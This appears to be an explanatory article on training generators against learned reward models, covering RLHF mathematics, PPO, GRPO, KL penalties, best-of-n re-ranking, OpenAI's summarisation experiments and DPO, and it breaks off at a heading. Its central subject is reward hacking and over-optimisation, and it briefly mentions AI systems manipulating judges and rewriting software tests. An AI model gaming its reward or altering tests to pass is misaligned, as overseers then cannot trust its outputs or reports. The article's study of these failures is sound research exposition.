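# Training a generator against a learned reward model: how its errors are exploited and what re-ranking can prevent

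## How a generator is trained on predicted reward, and how that differs from imitation

A generator is a model that produces an output for a prompt, such as a summary of an article, a translation, a picture, or a reply in a chat. Developers usually start by training it on a very large amount of existing text or images. They then train it to produce outputs similar to examples of the job done well, which is called imitation or supervised fine-tuning. Many developers next build a second model, the reward model, which predicts how good people would find an output, and they adjust the generator so that its own outputs get higher predictions. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and ChatGPT made it famous.

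Training a generator against a reward model amounts to a search for outputs with high predicted reward, and some of the highest predictions are wrong. Predicted reward can then keep rising while the quality people wanted falls, a stage that researchers call over-optimisation. They use the term reward hacking for gains that come from the reward model's errors rather than from better outputs. One alternative is re-ranking, which leaves the generator unchanged, draws several outputs from it, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Re-ranking relies on the same fallible predictions, but applies them only to outputs that the unmodified generator already produces.

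For a prompt $x$, the generator assigns each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y|x)$. The reference generator $\pi_0$ is the generator before reward training. The true reward $r(x,y)$ is the quality people actually want. It is not available during training, which uses only the predicted reward $\hat r(x,y)$.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Good demonstrations are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct output. People find it easier to say which of two outputs is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives both reasons for collecting comparisons and illustrates the data with a pair from PRISM, a collection of rated conversations. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, named Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 said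 it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's reply.

The winning reply was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious. We cannot tell from one comparison which of these qualities made it win, and a reward model trained on many thousands of such pairs may give higher scores for length or caution as well as correctness.

To get from winners to scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

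$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_1)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y_1)} + e^{\hat r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen output and $y_r$ for the rejected one, each comparison contributes the loss

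$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen output scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Pairs that are already ranked correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change the model.

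The reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer added. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, describes the standard design, in which this layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the output into one number. Developers commonly make only one pass over the comparison data, because further passes lead to overfitting.

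Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a predicted reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself. The formula also makes assumptions that human judgement only roughly meets. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject points out that preferences drift while people label, depend on framing, and can be circular. Annotators also differ from one another, but the standard formula treats them as one judge. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) adds that the formula was made for matches among players, whereas in reward modelling only a limited number of outputs are compared, each with few others. The score for nearly every output that a generator could produce is therefore extrapolated from comparisons of other outputs.

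### Two gradients built from the same vector

Imitation and reward optimisation both change the generator's parameters $\theta$ in small steps, using the vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the output $y$ fastest. For text, this vector is a sum with one term per token, the word fragments that the generator emits one at a time.

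Imitation starts from a fixed dataset $D$ of prompts and good outputs, and makes those outputs more probable. Its step follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

Reward optimisation instead tries to raise the expected predicted reward of whatever the generator itself produces. For one prompt that quantity is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\hat r(x,y).$$

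The predicted rewards do not depend on $\theta$; only the probabilities do. Differentiating therefore gives $\sum_y \hat r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x)$. Nobody can compute that sum, since it runs over every possible text. But the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the generator's own outputs:

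$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

The developer can estimate the average score from samples. They sample an output from the generator, score it with the reward model, and move the generator's parameters in the direction that makes that output more probable, by an amount proportional to the score. This procedure doesn't require the reward model's derivative or an explanation of why the score is high.

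The gradient estimate is very noisy, so developers subtract a baseline $b$ from the score, often the batch average. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$ equals $b$ times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training raises an output's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

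The two gradients differ in where $y$ comes from and how it is weighted. In imitation, a person or another system wrote $y$ beforehand, and every example has equal weight. In reward optimisation, the current generator writes $y$, and the weight is based on the reward model's score and may be negative. Each step slightly changes the generator's outputs, and the next step trains on those new outputs. Over thousands of steps, the generator can arrive at outputs that no demonstrator wrote and no rater saw.

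That reach is much of the method's appeal. In *Lecture 10* of his course, Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) on a visual navigation task, where a program checked the answers in place of a learned reward model. They trained a model with one set of direction words (north, east) and tested it with another (left, right). Reward training, in which the model learns from its own outputs, raised accuracy with the new words from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation cut it to 1.3%.

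### What PPO and GRPO add

Most reward training of language models uses a refinement of this gradient, and two such methods are common. One, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is designed for taking several steps from each batch, which developers want to do because generating outputs takes a lot of computation. After the first step, the generator is no longer the one that produced the batch, so PPO weights each term by the ratio of an output's probability under the current generator to its probability under the version that drew it, usually token by token. It also removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, an output with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 20% more probable than when it was drawn. PPO also trains a value model, a network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to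 come, and uses its predictions as the baseline.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, dispenses with the value model. It draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes each advantage by comparison within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{\hat r_i - \text{mean}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_G)}{\text{std}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_G)}.$$

This saves the memory that another large network would occupy. But as Lambert notes, the division gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores hardly vary. With a learned reward model, the ranking may well be least reliable on those prompts, and the formula scales up a trivial difference in score to the same size as a large one.

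Neither algorithm changes the goal of training. PPO's band limits how far the generator can move from its own recent version in each batch, but many small moves can still take it far from $\pi_0$.

### Why the reward model's errors start to matter

Write the predicted reward as true reward plus error, $\hat r = r + e$. The gradient then splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big].$$

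Predicted reward can rise because the outputs improve or because the reward model's errors favour them more. Training uses only the total, so it reinforces both kinds of gain equally. Imitation copies the faults in its examples, but it does not push the generator towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

The reward model's errors also grow as training proceeds, because the generator's outputs change. A reward model learns from comparisons among outputs that some generator produced earlier, and it may be accurate on similar outputs. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, high predicted reward goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation pushes the generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. Surface features that used to accompany quality then largely determine the scores of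 those outputs.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised generator earns high predicted reward on new prompts too. Lambert draws this distinction in *Lecture 9* and relays three sources of error from John Schulman, a co-author of PPO: the reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, it learns from limited data, and the generator then trains too hard against it. Collecting more comparisons helps with the limited data, but not with a quality that the reward model cannot represent.

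The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise them. In the *regressional* effect, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so choosing the highest scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In the *extremal* effect, optimisation leads to cases outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. In the *causal* effect, the measure rests on a feature that accompanies the goal but does not cause it, so producing more of the feature does not produce more of the goal. In the *adversarial* effect, an agent with its own aims manipulates the measure.

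Answer length is the standard example of the causal effect. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to credit length, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They judged the models in their experiments too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not hold for models strong enough to use them. By 2026, Wang and colleagues' catalogue of reward hacking included manipulated judges and rewritten software tests.

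The harm from the regressional effect depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose true reward and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Then, on average, half of any increase in predicted reward is an increase in true reward, so stronger selection still improves outputs, at half the apparent rate. This changes when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large values are rare but not negligible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the score as the sum of goal and error, and shows that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, higher scores are correlated with worse results among the highest-scoring cases.

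### Charging the generator for moving away

The usual safeguard is a penalty on distance from the reference generator. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right],$$

which measures how much more probable the optimised generator's outputs have become, as an average logarithm. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Training then maximises

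$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of a nat in units of predicted reward. A frozen copy of $\pi_0$ runs alongside the training and supplies the probabilities for the comparison.

This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1:

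$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\hat r = \lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \lambda \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. Real training only approximates this, because a network cannot represent every distribution and training stops after finitely many steps.

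The same algebra shows that penalised reward training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, an average over the generator's own outputs, whereas imitation minimises the divergence in the other direction, an average over the examples. The imitation loss is therefore large if the generator gives almost no probability to some of the examples, but under reward training the generator can abandon a whole style of output with little increase in loss, provided that the outputs it keeps score well.

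An error $\delta$ in the predicted reward multiplies an output's weight by $\exp(\delta/\lambda)$. Overrating an output by 1.4 multiplies its weight by about 4 at $\lambda = 1$ and by about 1,100 at $\lambda = 0.2$. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats RLHF as this kind of exponential tilting and finds that it can amplify a misspecified reward. For cases where the objective may change, he recommends learning first and applying preferences afterwards.

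Practitioners choose $\lambda$ by trial and error. In the first work to apply RLHF to language models, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) set a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\lambda$ by at most 2% after each batch to stay near it. Later work used a small fixed value, and by 2026 several prominent recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, had no penalty. Lambert links this change to the growing use of rewards from programs that check an answer, which are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. He also cites evidence that training a generator on its own outputs favours solutions close to the starting point even without a penalty. His group tested a small penalty in a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group left it out.

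### Best-of-n

The simplest form of re-ranking is best-of-n, which draws $n$ independent outputs from $\pi_0$ for each prompt, scores them all with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The parameters never change. The extra computation happens at the time of use, because every answer requires generating and scoring $n$ outputs.

Although nobody trains anything, the procedure as a whole behaves like a new generator, and its distance from $\pi_0$ has a formula. Replace each output's score by its rank among all outputs of $\pi_0$, as a number $u$ between 0 and 1. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, which gives

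$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0.64 nats at $n = 4$, 3.17 at $n = 64$, and only 5.91 at $n = 1{,}000$. Each doubling of $n$ adds at most about 0.7 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which researchers had quoted as an equality for years, is exact only when the draws never tie and is otherwise an upper bound. Its counterexample has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. For long texts the formula is usually close, because the same text seldom comes up twice in $n$ draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to continuous outputs, including those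 of common image generators.

### Three outputs, worked through

A very small case shows how these pieces interact. Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs.

| Output | Probability under π0 | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The reward model is exactly right about A and B, which make up 98% of what the reference generator produces. It badly overrates C. If raters compare random pairs from $\pi_0$, about 96% of the pairs do not contain C, so the reward model would look excellent when tested on such pairs.

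Best-of-n returns C whenever C is among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. It returns B only if all $n$ draws are B, which happens with probability $0.49^n$, and it returns A otherwise. The penalised generator's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{\hat r/\lambda}$.

| Method | Share of C | KL from π0 (nats) | Mean predicted reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
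| π0 alone (n = 1) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.28 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.73 | 2.45 | 1.34 | 0.32 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.55 |

Predicted reward rises with every increase in $n$. True reward is highest at $n = 4$ and then falls, and at $n = 64$ it is less than half of what the reference generator achieves without selection. Over the first few draws, selection mostly helps because the reward model picks A over B. Once A is nearly certain to have appeared, further draws only make C more likely to appear. The exact divergences are lower than the formula's 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 because the same output is often drawn more than once.

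Gradient training without a penalty goes through the same two phases. If each output has its own adjustable parameter, the logarithm of its weight, the first step raises A's parameter by 0.066, lowers B's by 0.081 and raises C's by only 0.015, because the generator rarely draws C. As A becomes more probable, the average score approaches 0.9, A's advantage shrinks towards zero, and C is left as the only output that scores above the average. The optimum puts all the probability on C, for a predicted reward of 1.5 and a true reward of 0.1. GRPO can speed up the shift to C. In a group of four draws consisting of A, A, B and C, the mean score is 0.975, so both copies of A receive an advantage of −0.23, even though A is the best output, while C receives +1.61.

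At $\lambda = 1$ the penalty keeps the generator so close to $\pi_0$ that true reward barely improves, from 0.737 to 0.745. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the generator has moved about as far from $\pi_0$ as best-of-16, with a higher predicted reward and a lower true reward. This happens because the penalised solution attains the highest predicted reward possible at its divergence, and here producing C raises predicted reward with the least divergence.

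The comparison depends on the size of the error, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the penalised solution uses their magnitude. If the reward model gave C a score of 15, the true reward from best-of-n would stay the same for every n, but the penalised generator at $\lambda = 1$ would almost always produce C. If it gave C a score of 0.95, just above A, best-of-64 would still return C 73% of the time and give a true reward of 0.32. The penalised generator at $\lambda = 0.2$ would produce C only 4% of the time and give a true reward of 0.81.

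## Summarising posts: imitation, reward training and re-ranking on one task

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared imitation, reward training and best-of-n on summarising Reddit posts, and paid people to judge the summaries. Their models were tiny by the standards of 2026, so the preference rates they measured are out of date. The experiment still matters because the team deliberately kept optimising after the summaries had stopped improving, and published the results.

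### A precursor that learned to copy

A year earlier, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had applied reward training to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. Training with 5,000 comparisons was enough for people to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time.

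Summarisation went less well. The team collected 60,000 comparisons for Reddit posts and for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with a labeller picking the best of four summaries each time. Labellers preferred the generator's summary to the human-written reference for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the generator had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and it lost to a baseline that returned the first three sentences.

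Copying did make the summaries more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 of the copier's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, against 8 and 19 for a generator trained by imitation, which paraphrased and often mixed up names. The researchers had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences because that was a fast way to confirm accuracy. Two researchers agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Much of the problem was therefore already in the labellers' comparisons, where a KL penalty cannot correct it.

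The labellers' preference for copied sentences was partly defensible, though. Stiennon and colleagues later found that their own, more closely supervised labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary. They reviewed 143 of these comparisons, focusing on the 20 in which the copied sentences had won by at least three points on a seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. But on Reddit posts, copied sentences did badly with the new labellers, which suggests that poor labelling did explain the 2019 result there.

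A bug in the 2019 project reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with the penalty reversed too, the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the reversed reward favoured such text. While the researchers slept, the generator soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening.

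### One task, three methods

For the second attempt, the team put much of its effort into the labels. It hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, according to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what they thought its summary meant. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and they received regular feedback. On one set of comparisons between two summaries, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

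Stiennon and colleagues started from about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary of their own, and kept 123,169. About two-thirds of these concerned relationships. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the influence of length on the judgements. On this material they compared three ways of getting a summary:

- **Imitation.** They trained generators of up to 13 billion parameters to reproduce the posters' summaries.
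- **Reward training.** They fitted reward models to 64,832 comparisons, then used PPO to train generators of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on about a million summaries each, starting from the imitation-trained versions.
- **Best-of-n.** They used up to 2,048 draws per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation-trained generator.

The KL penalty measured distance from the imitation-trained generator, and its strength, λ, strongly affected how far the generator moved. In runs against one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, the generator ended 3.8 nats away at λ = 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05, the value used in the main runs.

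| Generator | How often people preferred its summary to the poster's own |
|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, imitation | 43% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, reward training | 61% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, reward training | 70% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 65% |

A reward-trained model thus beat an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the reward-trained models learned to write close to the maximum permitted length. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers gave an overall score of 7 out of 7 to 45% of the larger reward-trained generator's summaries, 23% of the posters' own and 20% of those from an imitation-trained generator of the same size. Imitation had come close to the quality of the posters' summaries it was trained to copy, which is about the most it could be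 expected to achieve.

Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers judged best-of-n and PPO similar in quality at equal predicted reward. PPO, however, had moved farther from the starting generator to reach that reward. A perfectly trained penalised generator would have needed no more divergence than best-of-n, so some of PPO's divergence must have come from changes that did not raise the predicted reward. Ziegler and colleagues had already seen training fall short of the optimum on a task where they could estimate it. Their generator was still well short after 2 million outputs, though further training closed most of the gap.

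The team also used best-of-n to test ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Selecting for ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting for predicted reward did, and human preference for the summaries peaked at a much lower level.

### Past the peak

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of optimising more strongly against a reward model by training a series of generators against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. Labellers then compared the generated summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries in the labellers' judgment. With more optimisation, human preference fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined, until predicted reward and human preference were negatively correlated.

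OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Reference summaries were part of the reward model's training data, so the scores stopped being useful at roughly the point where they rose above the range for good human-written summaries.

One post was from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics. OpenAI shows three summaries of it at different strengths of optimisation. One asks whether 28 is too late to start. Another includes more facts and asks whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA". The over-optimised one begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a demand to change a "dumbass" policy. The same generator's summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a lost job follow almost the same template. Someone "stubbornly"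 does something, followed by a run of question marks, "negatively effecting", the misspelling "thoght wise" and a closing "pls halp". Each summary still conveys roughly what its post was about.

That generator was 250 nats from its starting point. For a summary of about 48 tokens, this is about 5 nats per token, so a typical token was more than a hundred times as probable as before training. Best-of-n cannot reach that distance in practice. By the formula in the previous section, 2,048 draws give at most 6.6 nats, and 250 nats would take about $e^{251}$ draws.

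Tests of the final reward models suggest where the template came from. The researchers took reference summaries from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where posters do not ask for advice, and added the sentence "What should I do?" to each. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher in about 66% of cases. Most of its training posts were about relationships, and their writers often wanted advice, so a good summary would usually have included the request. The over-optimised "pls halp" looks like an extreme form of this association. The larger reward model made the same mistake in only about a quarter of cases, but it was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher about two-thirds of the time, whereas human judges preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

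Ordinary accuracy checks gave only weak evidence of a problem. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of summary pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained generator and on 62.3% of pairs from the reward-trained one. But agreement among the labellers themselves fell even more, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so much of the reward model's decline may be because the better summaries were harder to tell apart.

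### Did the reward training matter?

Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons for imitation's weaker results. Its loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. Training also raises the probability of poor examples along with good ones. Finally, a generator trained only on human text can produce worse text when it has to continue from its own output.

Soon after publication, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected in *on learning to summarize* that none of this required reinforcement learning. Poor-quality data is a problem for comparisons too, and any method that trains on a generator's own outputs can address the third difficulty. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Canada, a person could mark the word "Canada", and training could make that word less probable there, without a reward model. The post also questioned the evaluation, because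 the final judges appeared to be the labellers whose preferences had trained the reward model, and people would be expected to like the output of a system fitted to their own taste.

The second complaint is partly fair, although the researchers checked the labellers on the main evaluation and agreed with them 73% of the time, as often as labellers agreed with one another. The researchers acknowledge a larger gap. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and they considered it too expensive to spend the same time on writing excellent summaries for a generator to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that reward training on careful comparisons beats imitating what Reddit users happened to write, but not whether labellers' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them.

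The best-of-n result is the paper's most useful evidence on whether reinforcement learning was necessary. If re-ranking gave similar quality at the same predicted reward, the improvement came mainly from the reward model, and PPO's contribution was to achieve it without generating hundreds of summaries per post. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the basic result outside OpenAI. They rebuilt the whole procedure with the open Pythia models, documented more than 20 implementation details, and again found gains that grew with model size. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

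### Why go through a reward model at all?

Comparisons record which of two summaries is better, which the posters' summaries alone do not, so training on them can beat imitation. But developers can train a generator on the comparisons directly, so this does not explain why they should fit a reward model first. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes why any benefit from this extra step is puzzling. A reward model is computed from the comparisons and the model it starts from, and processing data cannot add information to it. Sampling from the generator does not add any either, because the reward model, rather than a person, labels the new samples.

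The direct method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the previous section's solution of the penalised objective, by which predicted reward is $\lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For two outputs to the same prompt, that term cancels in the difference. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss for the reward model then turns into a loss for the generator itself:

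$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_0(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_0(y_r|x)}\right).$$

The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then a generator against it gives the same generator as DPO. Suppose that reward models and generators can express exactly the same scoring functions, where a generator's score for a text is its log-probability relative to $\pi_0$. Fitting the comparisons then selects the same function in both cases, and penalised reward training produces the generator that corresponds to it. The proof also assumes perfect optimisation and a network able to represent the best generator.

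Training through a reward model worked better in practice than training directly on the comparisons. The experiments used Pythia models and the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and GPT-4o judged the results in place of people. Both routes used the DPO loss to keep everything else equal. In the reward-model route, the generator wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new training pair.

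| Training | Win rate against references, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Reward-model route after imitation | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Reward-model route after DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of DPO over the human comparisons raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training steps do not account for the difference.

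The paper then tests three possible explanations for the gap. The gap remained when both routes used the same regulariser, so a failure by DPO to hold the generator near its starting point does not seem to explain it. Another possibility is that the additional samples make optimisation easier, even though they contain no new information. Nearly tripling the number of prompts counts against this, since it moved the win rates only from 56.1% to 56.6% and from 60.8% to 61.2%. To test whether reward models benefit more from varied data, the researchers replaced the human comparisons with a narrower set, in which all the summaries came from the imitation-trained generator and GPT-4o picked the winners. Adding the reward-model route after DPO still raised the win rate, from 56.8% to 65.2%.

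One explanation that was not ruled out is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar outputs. They predicted held-out comparisons better than generators trained on the same data, and they were better at picking winners in best-of-n. But this explanation leaves open why two networks with the same starting point and the same data should differ.

The paper supports the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Many generators fit a limited set of comparisons about equally well, and DPO has to choose among all of them. Fitting a reward model first favours a simple scoring function, and reward training then limits the search to generators that are optimal for such a function. If people's standards are fairly simple, this excludes many bad generators, even though the reward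 model adds no information beyond the comparisons.

Three results fit this account. In best-of-n, a reward model much smaller than the generator picked summaries nearly as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one was not clearly better. On two-word summaries, which should be about as hard to judge as to write, the reward-model route added only about one percentage point to DPO's 21.9%. When the target was similarity to a hidden reference, measured with ROUGE, the reward-model route gave no improvement, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for DPO alone.

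These last two tests are less decisive than they look. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than full ones, so the comparisons cover more of them, and an advantage in generalising to unfamiliar outputs would also shrink. With hidden references, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to improve the generator. The preference for simple functions would also help to explain how reward training fails, since "longer is better" and "end by asking for help" are very simple scoring functions.

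### What carries over to new material

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* cites several studies from 2025 in which learning to verify answers also beat imitation on reasoning tasks, including the navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues from the previous section. Lambert adds that imitation tends to make a model forget what it could do before, and traces both this and reward training's advantage on unfamiliar material to the mathematics of the two objectives. Reward training adjusts the probabilities of outputs the generator already produces, whereas imitation can pull it towards text it would hardly ever have written.

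The Reddit experiment had already provided some evidence of better generalisation in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained generators on news articles without further training. On the seven-point scale, labellers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter reward-trained generator an average of 5.25 and its imitation-trained counterpart 4.41. A generator of the same size trained directly on news summaries scored 5.4, with summaries nearly twice as long. Part of the advantage over the imitation-trained Reddit model again came from length, as the reward-trained summaries averaged 175 characters and the others 127. By the paper's estimates of how much each extra 100 characters raised the rating, length would explain between a fifth and a half of the difference.

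## Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for human judgement

In the summarisation experiments, people had to judge summaries at every strength of optimisation, so each point on the curve was expensive. Tracing such curves precisely for many reward models of different sizes would have taken far more labels than anyone was likely to pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a large reward model.

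### A large reward model as the judge

The gold reward model, whose score the researchers treated as the truth, had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used. They shifted the scores so that the starting generator averaged zero, and they left out the KL penalty in all but one experiment.

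The gold model makes mistakes too. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, with a predicted reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it ranked a tornado highest, with a predicted reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it chose a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, although most people would prefer the sponge. The experiment therefore measures how far optimisation against a small reward model departs from the scores of a larger one. It does not measure the further gap between the larger model's scores and what people want, which the researchers name as their main limitation.

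### Two formulas

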